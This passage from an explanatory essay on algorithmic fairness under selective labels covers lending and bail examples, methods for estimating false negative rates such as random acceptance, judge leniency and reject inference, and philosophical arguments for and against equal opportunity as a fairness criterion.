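Their alternative spreads the exploration over time. In each round, the lender uses its trained classifier for types of applicant whose outcomes it has seen often enough, and accepts a few people of other types to learn about them. A cap on the share of accepted people who default limits losses. In the example, 150 of the 810 accepted applicants default, or 18.5%. With a cap of 20%, the bank could also accept about 20 of the 1,190 people it normally rejects, chosen at random, and with a cap of 25%, about 95. In tests on census and German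 credit data, the method increased true positive rates for all groups with only a small loss of utility. But a strict cap slows learning, and in the meantime the lender keeps rejecting people who would repay.

Random acceptance also gives a direct estimate of the false negative rate. Suppose the bank gives loans to a random tenth of the people it would otherwise reject: 44 in group A and 75 in group B. On average, 12 in each group repay. Multiplying by ten gives an estimate of 120 people in each group who would repay but whom the usual rule rejects, so the rule's estimated false negative rates are 20% for group A and 40% for group B. The experiment leads to 95 bad loans, compared with 950 if the bank accepted everyone. But with so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between the two rates runs from about 6 to 34 percentage points.

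Lenders rarely collect data on randomly approved loans. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) had such a sample from a real lender in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, and knew of only one earlier group of studies with anything similar. They found that tests on previously accepted customers give misleading results.

### Lenient and strict judges

When several people make decisions, differences in their strictness can reveal some of what selection hides. New York City assigns bail judges to cases in a way that is close to random, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Suppose a strict judge releases 60% of defendants, and 25% of those released miss a court date or are arrested again. A lenient judge releases 80%, and the figure is 30%. A straight line through these points reaches 35% at a release rate of 100%. This suggests that 65% of all defendants would commit no misconduct if released.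 The lenient judge releases 80% × 70% = 56% of all defendants without later misconduct, so this judge's true positive rate is 56/65, and the false negative rate is 14%. ("Positive" here means someone who merits release.)

Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2021) applied this idea in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms* to 595,186 New York City cases and 268 judges. They trained an algorithm to recommend release, then audited it. When it recommended release for 73% of defendants, the same share that the city released, it did so 7.9 percentage points more often for white defendants than for Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct.

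That average combines two different gaps. Among people who would commit misconduct if released, their estimates imply that the algorithm would release 65% of white defendants and 49% of Black defendants. Among people who would not, the estimated gap is only 1 to 3 points and is not statistically distinguishable from zero. These estimates are good evidence that the algorithm violated equalized odds, but not that it violated equal opportunity.

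When Arnold and colleagues used only the defendants whom judges had released, their estimate of the average disparity was 1.2 points lower. They conclude that selective labels could bias the estimate only slightly in this setting. But New York judges released nearly three quarters of defendants, while Lending Club accepted about 14% of the applications described above. A lender that selective has much less reason to trust an estimate based only on accepted people.

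The method also relies on extrapolation. Some judges release 85% of defendants or more, but none releases everyone, so the last part of the line is an assumption. Without that assumption, the data give only a range for the share of defendants who would commit no misconduct. In the example, 56% of the lenient judge's defendants are released and commit no misconduct, and 20% are detained. The share is therefore between 56% and 76%, and the lenient judge's false negative rate is between 0% and 26%. The strict judge's cases give a wider range for the share, from 45% to 85%. Both judges see similar defendants, so the true share must lie in both ranges. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) proves that bounds derived from several deciders can be tight, meaning that any value inside them is consistent with the data. Narrowing them further would take another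 assumption or more data.

In *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data* (2025), the same economists used the New York cases to build a fairer risk score. Among defendants with the same misconduct potential, a conventional score was 2.5 points higher for Black defendants than for white defendants, partly because the Black defendants had more prior felony convictions. They estimated such differences for each input, subtracted them and trained a new score on the adjusted inputs. This removed the disparity and reduced mean squared error by 12.1%.

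The gain in accuracy came from correcting for selection, which alone reduced the error by about 12.5%. Removing the disparity then raised the error slightly, though Arnold and colleagues call the overall result a rare "free lunch". The adjustment also uses race explicitly, which may expose whoever adopts it to legal challenge.

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, study whether a regulator who can't see rejected people's outcomes could still show that a better algorithm exists. They can sometimes construct an alternative that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever those outcomes are. But here they measure fairness by acceptance rates, which are fully visible. For other measures, they assume that selection depended only on recorded features. Even then, their framework averages losses over everyone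 in a group, so, like Than's, it doesn't compare false negative rates.

### Predicting the missing outcomes

A lender that has run no experiment, and whose decision-makers don't differ in whom they approve, can still try to predict whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Credit analysts call this reject inference. According to *Reject Inference* (2025), some analysts attribute any benefit to chance, while others expect moderate improvements. Using data from randomly approved loans, Kozodoi and colleagues found evidence of a modest benefit when the predictions were used to train a score. They found a larger benefit when the predictions were used to evaluate a score, and estimated that this could raise profit by about 8% if the lender used the evaluation to decide how many people to accept.

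Accepted people may differ from rejected ones even when their recorded features match. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) re-examines data from a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants, 169 of whom defaulted after being accepted. It concludes that the data can't identify the difference that reject inference is meant to correct. It also cites a 2026 finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that repeated retraining with reject inference can raise accuracy while recall collapses.

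Valdrighi and colleagues show how prediction errors distort the equal opportunity gap. For a group with rejection rate r,

measured true positive rate = true positive rate × (1 − r × e/m),

where e is the average amount by which the predictor overestimates repayment among rejected people, and m is the share of the whole group counted as repayers after the predictions. Suppose the bank's predictor is right about group A but expects only 45 of the 750 rejected people in group B to repay, when 120 would. Then r is 0.75, e is −0.1 and m is 0.225. The measured true positive rate is 60% × 1.33 = 80%, the same as in group A. An error of 10 points in the predictions has hidden a gap of 20 points.

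The true gap is sure to be small only if both the measured gap and the possible distortion are small. Valdrighi and colleagues built a learning algorithm, SELLF, designed to limit both. It accepts some riskier applicants so that the people whose outcomes are known remain similar to those it rejects. They tested it in a simulated lending market where people's credit scores rise when they repay and fall when they default.

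| Algorithm | Average gap in true positive rates | Final resources, from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, which only maximises reward | 38 points | 1,625 |
| POCAR, which measures fairness among accepted people | 37 points | 1,627 |
| POCAR with everyone's true outcomes | 5 points | 1,157 |
| SELLF | 3 points | 1,246 |

POCAR's fairness constraint had almost no effect when it used data only on accepted people, because the gap it was meant to reduce always appeared to be zero. SELLF nearly eliminated the true gap, but its profit was about 61% lower, at 246 instead of 625. Its guarantee requires that every type of applicant it might reject has had some chance of acceptance in the past. A variant that always rejected the least promising applicants broke this requirement but still kept the gap to 5 points, with a profit of 326.

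## Whether unequal false negative rates are unfair

In the simulated lending market that Valdrighi and colleagues studied, a lender gave up 61% of its profit to nearly eliminate the gap in true positive rates. Such a sacrifice needs a moral justification, and supporters of equal opportunity offer three main ones. They argue that people who merit a benefit should have the same chance of getting it whatever their group, that decision-makers should bear the consequences of their poor predictions, and that a gap in false negative rates reveals neglect of a group. Critics answer that a lender can treat every applicant alike and still end up with unequal rates.

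### The case for equal rates

In the running example, among applicants who would repay a loan, those in group B are twice as likely to be rejected as those in group A. If applicants merit a loan because they would repay it, they all have the same claim to one. Equal opportunity is the only common criterion that compares just the applicants who would repay. Demographic parity also counts those who would default, and predictive parity leaves out everyone the bank rejects.

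This argument measures merit by the eventual outcome, which is open to question. Suppose two loan applicants have identical finances when they apply, but one would later lose a job and default. If the bank rejects both, only the other applicant counts as wrongly rejected. Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models*, point out that the law often judges people by risk instead. For example, it punishes all drunk drivers similarly, although only some cause an accident. If merit in lending also depended on risk, two applicants with the same chance of repaying would deserve the same decision, whatever happened later.

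Hardt and colleagues argue that the lender, rather than the borrowers, should bear the burden of poor predictions. When a lender that only maximises profit can't identify the good borrowers in a small group, it rejects them, and it has little reason to improve its predictions because the group is small. Under equal opportunity, poor predictions lead to more bad loans, so the lender has a reason to collect more information, such as the rent records in the running example.

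However, the lender can shift part of the burden to applicants, as the bank does when its most accurate rule with equal false negative rates rejects more creditworthy people in group A.

A gap in false negative rates can reveal neglect. Suppose the bank collected no information about individuals in group B and gave all of them the group's base rate, 0.3, as a score. With a threshold of 0.5, it would reject everyone in the group. The scores would be calibrated and the threshold would be the same for both groups, but the false negative rate would be 100% in group B and 20% in group A.

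Neglecting to learn about a group's members can also lower the group's false negative rate. If the bank knew nothing about individuals in group A, everyone in it would score 0.6 and get a loan, so the rate would be zero. Ignorance raises the rate only when it leaves creditworthy people below the threshold. Hardt and colleagues accordingly describe their criterion as a way to find problems that need investigation, not as proof of fairness or unfairness.

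### Deriving the criterion from equality of opportunity

The philosopher John Rawls held that people with the same talent, and the same willingness to use it, should have the same prospects whatever their social background. Economists express this by dividing the influences on a person's life into "effort" (everything we may hold the person accountable for) and "circumstance" (everything else). A policy satisfies Rawlsian equality of opportunity if people with the same effort have the same distribution of utility whatever their circumstance.

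Heidari and colleagues apply this to classifiers by defining a person's utility as

u = what the person receives − what the person deserves.

Suppose a loan is worth 1, and people deserve one if and only if they would repay it. Then u can take the following values.

| | Gets a loan | Is rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 0 | −1 |
| Would default | 1 | 0 |

Among people who would repay, utility is distributed equally across groups when each group has the same chance of −1, which is the false negative rate. Among people who would default, each group must have the same chance of 1, which is the false positive rate. Together, these conditions are equalized odds. Equal opportunity requires only equal false negative rates, so it protects people from getting less than they deserve but doesn't limit undeserved gains.

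The derivation assumes that people are accountable for their true outcomes. Heidari and colleagues warn that past injustice may have affected those outcomes. A borrower might default because nobody in the family had savings to help with a missed payment, and equal opportunity would offer that person no protection.

If we assume that everyone deserves the same, the Rawlsian condition becomes demographic parity. Luck egalitarianism, a different theory, leads to predictive parity if we assume that people are accountable for their predicted risk. Luck egalitarians compare a person's effort with that of others in the same circumstances. Suppose two women, Alice and Anna, have five and three years of education, and two men, Ben and Bob, have seven and five. A Rawlsian who counts education as effort would give Alice the same job prospects as Bob. A luck egalitarian would give her the same prospects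 as Ben, because each has the most education among applicants of their sex.

On this view, the impossibility theorems describe a conflict between moral assumptions that we would rarely want to make together. Someone who believes that people who would repay have an equal claim to loans need not regret losing predictive parity. But we can't use the framework to decide which assumption is right for lending, and Heidari and colleagues leave that decision to the people affected and to experts in the field.

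They also note the objection that strict equality of any kind can be achieved by making the better-off group worse off. Some egalitarians would allow a gap if it improved the prospects of the worst-off group. These egalitarians would have no reason to support Pleiss and colleagues' method of withholding scores, which equalises generalised false negative rates without helping anyone.

### Error rates as a warning sign

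In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020), a law professor, defends error rates as a measure of fairness on different grounds. She argues that calibration concerns what we should believe about a person, whereas fairness usually concerns how we act. Acting requires balancing false positives against false negatives. The jurist William Blackstone thought it better to let ten guilty people escape than to make one innocent person suffer, while airport security staff accept many false alarms to avoid missing one terrorist.

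Suppose juries needed proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict white defendants, but could convict black defendants if guilt was more likely than not. This would plainly be discrimination. Hellman argues that we could describe the same wrong as applying Blackstone's ratio to white defendants only, and therefore compares groups by the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. In ProPublica's COMPAS data, this ratio was 1.6 for black defendants and 0.49 for white defendants, as if the courts considered false alarms less serious when the defendant was black.

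Hellman then concedes that this appearance is misleading. If the police arrested the first 100 people they met on the street, a court applying its usual standard of proof would release far more people for each one it convicted. The different evidence would change the ratio even though the standard stayed the same. Unequal ratios are therefore only a reason to look for biased data or past injustice. Arrest records, for example, depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes.

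This is a good argument for investigating error rates, but it doesn't support equal opportunity in particular. The bank's best rule with equal opportunity has a false negative rate of 26.7% in both groups, but Hellman's ratio is 0.5 in group A and 0.7 in group B. Conversely, if the false positive and false negative rates were both 20% in one group and both 40% in the other, the ratios would be equal despite the unequal false negative rates.

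### The same threshold with different results

Hellman's concession concerns a problem called infra-marginality. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, Hedden (2021) credits Ian Ayres with first discussing it, in 2002, and Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel with introducing it into the debate about algorithms in 2018. Corbett-Davies and Goel hold that fairness concerns marginal cases, so the least promising applicant who gets a loan should be equally promising in every group. Error rates also depend on infra-marginal people, who are far from the cutoff.

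The bank's original rule passes this test, because it accepts people who score 0.6 and rejects people who score 0.4 in both groups. Its false negative rates differ because 72% of group A's repayers score 0.9, but only 30% of group B's do. Suppose another 300 people from group B apply, all with a score of 0.9, and 270 of them would repay. The bank still wrongly rejects 120 people in the group, but out of 570 repayers instead of 300. The false negative rate falls from 40% to 21%, although the bank hasn't changed its decision about anybody.

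Equalising the rates, however, requires the bank to treat similar people differently. Its best rule that satisfies equal opportunity gives a loan to everyone in group B who scores 0.4 (a 40% chance of repaying), but to only one in six of the people in group A who score 0.6 (a 60% chance).

This is a strong objection to treating every gap as discrimination. But the fairness of a common threshold depends on the information behind the scores. If the bank had rent records, it would see that half of the group B applicants who score 0.4 have a 70% chance of repaying. They fall below the cutoff only because the bank lacks those records. Hedden accepts that in real life people always dispute which cases are marginal, because they disagree about which features a prediction should use.

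### People, coins and rooms

To avoid that controversy, Hedden describes a case in which the right feature is obvious. Each person randomly receives a coin and randomly goes to one of two rooms. The coins are biased, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm uses the label as the person's score and predicts that their coin will land heads if the score is above 0.5.

| | Label | People | Coins that land heads | Prediction |
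|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room A | 0.75 | 12 | 9 | Heads |
| Room A | 0.125 | 8 | 1 | Tails |
| Room B | 0.6 | 10 | 6 | Heads |
| Room B | 0.4 | 10 | 4 | Tails |

Ten of the 20 coins in each room land heads, so the base rates are equal. The algorithm wrongly predicts tails for one of the ten heads in room A and four of the ten in room B, so the false negative rates are 10% and 40%. The false positive rates are 30% and 40%, and the positive predictive values are 75% and 60%.

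The algorithm ignores the rooms, uses the only relevant feature and makes the best possible predictions. Hedden concludes that it is perfectly fair, and that no criterion it violates can be necessary for fairness. Hedden considers 11 criteria and rules out all but calibration within groups on this basis. To give room B the same false negative rate as room A, the algorithm would have to predict heads for three quarters of the people in room B whose coins are labelled 0.4, although each of those predictions would probably be wrong.

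Hedden's conclusion is only about whether predictions are unfair to individuals because of their group. Hedden treats the fairness of decisions as a separate matter, since a lender might use fair predictions unfairly, or have good reason to set different thresholds for different groups. Hedden also doesn't claim that calibration is enough for fairness, and allows that a gap in error rates may be evidence that something is wrong. Fleisher develops this last idea in *Fairness Criteria as Evidence*. Fleisher argues that there are counterexamples to the claim that any statistical criterion is necessary or sufficient for fairness, so we should treat satisfying or violating the criteria as evidence about fairness.

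One objection is that rooms are nothing like races or sexes, because nobody has oppressed the people in room B and being there doesn't affect how their coins land. Hedden accepts these differences but replies that one counterexample is enough to show that a condition isn't necessary.

Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022), in *People are not coins*, accept that logic but argue that the result doesn't extend to most machine learning. We can find a coin's bias by tossing it a thousand times, but a lender can't observe one person's life a thousand times, so it predicts from data on other people who seem similar. Viganò and colleagues consider this wrong in itself, though often justifiable, because it fails to treat the person as an individual. A driver who pays more for insurance because other people of the same age have accidents has a complaint that a driver who pays more because of their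 own bad record doesn't. The benefits of prediction might outweigh that wrong only if the harm from mistakes is proportionate between groups, which might require equalized odds.

This shows only that equal error rates could be necessary when predictions rely on other people's data, not that they are. Viganò and colleagues don't claim to know which criterion, if any, is the right one. Hedden's second version of the example is harder to answer this way. In it, people scored by any calibrated algorithm that predicts loan defaults are sent to two rooms at random. The error rates may again differ between the rooms, but the algorithm isn't unfair to anyone because of their room, even if it learned from other people's data.

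A better reply is that chance alone rarely produces a large gap between large groups. If thousands of people went to each room at random, the two rooms would contain nearly the same mix of scores. When error rates differ persistently between races or sexes, something other than chance has given the groups different scores. That cause may be an injustice, which gives us a reason to investigate real gaps but not the gap between Hedden's rooms.

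### Whether anyone has a complaint

Long (2020) argues in *Fairness in machine learning* that unequal false positive rates give nobody a reason to complain, and says that similar arguments apply to false negatives. In the main example, a lecturer grades two sections of a course, and some students who deserve an A get a B. Long treats a B as the positive outcome, but these mistakes are false negatives in the sense used here, where deserving an A is positive.

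| | Section 1 | Section 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Students who deserve an A | 20 | 10 |
| Students who deserve a B | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given | 10 | 20 |
| Bs given to students who deserve an A | 2 | 4 |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |

Filbert, a student in section 2, deserves an A and gets a B. He complains that he was four times as likely to be misgraded as a student in section 1 who deserved an A. Long replies that the lecturer would have given the same paper the same grade in either section, and that a B is wrong 20% of the time in both. Filbert can complain about the mistake, but he has no reason to wish he had been in section 1. Long concludes that a gap in false negative rates isn't enough to make a procedure unfair if it gives nobody a reason to prefer another group, because then nobody has a complaint of unfairness.

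In a variation, the lecturer grades section 1 more harshly and gives 12 Bs there, three of them wrongly. Section 1's false negative rate is then 15%, still well below section 2's 40%, but Filbert should now prefer section 2.

The argument works because moving Filbert to another section wouldn't change his paper or how the lecturer reads it. But race and sex affect people's education, jobs and credit histories, and so the features that a lender sees. A lender may also know less about one group. If it collected payment records only from group A, a reliable payer in group B would have a good reason to prefer being in group A. Long would accept that complaint, but would see the gap in false negative rates as only a symptom of avoidable inaccuracy, or of a procedure chosen to disadvantage a group.

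People also disagree about which risk matters. Once Filbert has a B, the chance that it is wrong is 20% in either section. But before grading, a deserving student in section 2 had a 40% chance of getting a B, compared with 10% in section 1. Long thinks that only the risk given the available evidence matters, because the lecturer doesn't know who deserves an A. If decision-makers knew who deserved a benefit but couldn't give it to all of them, a fair lottery would give each deserving person the same chance. Long suspects that equal error rates seem attractive because they resemble such a lottery. In reality, decision-makers can equalise error rates only by holding equally promising people to different standards.

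Long's other main objection is that equal error rates can require changes that nobody would want. Suppose a city uses COMPAS ratings to give cash to people at high risk of re-offending. Equal false positive rates would require a higher threshold for black people, so fewer of them would get the money. The objection also applies to false negatives. With a cutoff of 5, the city would miss 28% of the black people who would re-offend and 48% of the white people who would, so equal opportunity would also shift help from black people to white people of lower risk. A supporter could reply that white people in need were being overlooked. Still, the case shows that equal opportunity favours whichever group has a larger share of its deserving members below the cutoff, which needn't be the disadvantaged group.

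One of Long's objections to equal false positive rates is weaker against equal opportunity. Long asks why we should equalise false positives instead of false negatives, when doing both is usually impossible. A defender of equal opportunity can answer that false negatives deny people a benefit they merit.

Long thinks that if a mistake does more harm in one group, that group should have a different threshold. Suppose wrongful rejection does twice as much harm as a bad loan in group B, perhaps because no other lender serves its members, while the two errors are equally harmful in group A. The formula for the best threshold then gives 1/3 for group B instead of 1/2. The bank would accept everyone in group B who scores 0.4 or more, and the group's false negative rate would fall from 40% to 26.7%. The gap between the groups would shrink from 20 points to 6.7, but as a by-product of taking people's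 interests into account.

Long also allows that error rates can matter indirectly. If a large share of the harmless people in one neighbourhood are in jail, each further wrongful detention may do more damage there than elsewhere, which could also justify a different threshold.

### Whether calibration is required instead

Long argues that a fair procedure requires calibration once decision-makers have set appropriate thresholds. If a rating of 8 meant an 80% risk for white defendants but only 60% for black defendants, a judge who detained everyone with that rating would unknowingly hold black defendants to a harsher standard. Loi and Heitz (2021), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that whether fairness requires calibration depends on how people use the scores. They equate unfairness with wrongful discrimination. Under the definition they adopt, a practice wrongfully discriminates,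 roughly, only if it treats members of a socially salient group worse and tends to leave them worse off than others.

In their first example, Ann and Bob use a service that estimates their chance of enjoying a film. Watching a film they like is worth 1, watching one they dislike is worth −1, and doing something else is worth 0. The expected value of watching is 2p − 1, where p is the true chance of enjoyment, so they should watch whenever p is above 0.5. If all values of p are equally common, Ann, whose scores are calibrated, gains 0.25 per recommendation on average. If the service overstates Bob's chances by 0.2, he watches every film with p above 0.3 and gains only 0.21 on average. A service that does this to men in general discriminates against them.

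Equal error rates wouldn't solve the problem. Two groups might watch the same number of films they should have skipped, but the average loss from each such film is 0.8 if p is 0.1 and only 0.2 if p is 0.4.

In the second example, a judge uses separate thresholds for women and men to equalise both error rates. A "high risk" label then means something different for each sex, which violates calibration. Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm whenever the judge detains someone who would not re-offend. They argue that equal error rates make the expected harm equal, so neither sex suffers discrimination.

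That conclusion holds only among people who would not re-offend. Suppose 70% of women and 40% of men would not, and the judge wrongly detains 20% of those people in each group. The judge then wrongly detains 14% of all female defendants and 8% of all male defendants. Women are no worse off only if we compare just the people who merit release, and equal opportunity already assumes that this is the right comparison. The underlying scores in the example can also be calibrated, since only the labels need to violate calibration. The example therefore gives a supporter of equal opportunity a consistent position, but it won't persuade someone who measures harm across the whole group or who cares about the scores themselves. Loi and Heitz agree with Hedden and Long that equal error rates are not always necessary for fairness.

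### Two scenarios that no error-rate test can separate

Hardt and colleagues constructed two scenarios in which a score that uses group membership has the same statistics as one based on wealth. These scenarios are a problem for both sides of this debate. Each has two groups of equal size, labeled g = 1 and g = −1. The outcome Y is 1 for repayment and −1 for default.

In the first scenario, 88% of people in group 1 repay and 12% of those in group −1 do. The lender sees each person's payment record X, which equals the outcome Y plus random noise from a normal distribution with variance 1. Among people with the same outcome, the record is independent of group. The most accurate score is X + g, where g is the person's group, so a lender using it adds 1 point for members of group 1 and subtracts 1 point for members of group −1.

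In the second scenario, the lender sees only wealth, W. The chance of repaying is

1 / (1 + e^(−2W)),

whatever the person's group, but group 1 is richer. The most accurate score is simply W.

Hardt and colleagues chose the distribution of wealth in each group to match that of X + g. The link between score and repayment is also the same in both scenarios. In the first scenario, the odds of repaying are e^(2g) before the lender sees the record, and the record multiplies them by e^(2X), which gives e^(2(X + g)). In the second, the odds are e^(2W). Group, outcome and score therefore have the same joint distribution in both scenarios. If the lender accepts everyone with a score above zero, both scenarios give the following results.

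| | Group 1 | Group −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 88% | 12% |
| Share accepted | 92% | 8% |
| False negative rate | 2.3% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 50% | 2.3% |

The lender can satisfy equalized odds by subtracting g from the score. Both error rates become 15.9% in both groups, and accuracy falls from 92% to 84%. In the first scenario, this removes the bonus, so the lender judges people by their payment records alone. In the second, it sets the wealth cutoff at 1 for group 1 and −1 for the other group, so people with the same wealth between −1 and 1 get different decisions because of their group. Hardt and colleagues call this a form of corrective discrimination. They defend it by arguing that uncertainty makes the score more closely related to group than the outcome is. With the original score, acceptance rates differ by 84 percentage points and repayment rates differ by 76.

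Both of the original scores therefore violate equal opportunity, including the one based only on wealth, and both satisfy calibration, including the one that rewards people for belonging to group 1. So neither criterion can be used to tell whether a lender is profiling people or responding to a real difference in their wealth.

Seeing the features as well may not help. All of them could come from a single population in which wealth equals payment record plus g, and the data alone wouldn't show which of these variables affects repayment. An auditor would need to know what the features mean and what causes what. For instance, evidence that people repay more often after an unexpected rise in income would support the second account.

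### Effects on people's lives

Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, argues that most definitions of algorithmic fairness reflect the interests of decision-makers, such as profit, instead of those of disadvantaged groups, and treat any departure from maximum profit as bias. This description fits the marginal test well, because applying a common threshold to calibrated scores minimises a lender's expected loss. It fits equal opportunity less well, since equalising false negative rates usually costs the lender money. But equal opportunity still uses repayment, the outcome that matters to the lender, to decide whose rejection counts as a mistake.

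Kasy proposes that researchers study how automated decisions change the distribution of welfare, both between groups and within them. An experiment by Heidari and colleagues, using data from American communities, suggests that equalizing errors can have very different results from improving welfare. Models that predicted crime rates with balanced errors left the disadvantaged group with much lower average utility than models designed to raise that group's utility. However, the researchers invented the utility functions for illustration, so the size of the difference is weak evidence about real communities.

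Under Kasy's approach, the bank would need to find out how gaining a loan under equal opportunity affects the 40 creditworthy people in group B, and how losing one affects the 40 in group A. It would also need to find out what happens to the 60 additional people in group B who borrow and then default.
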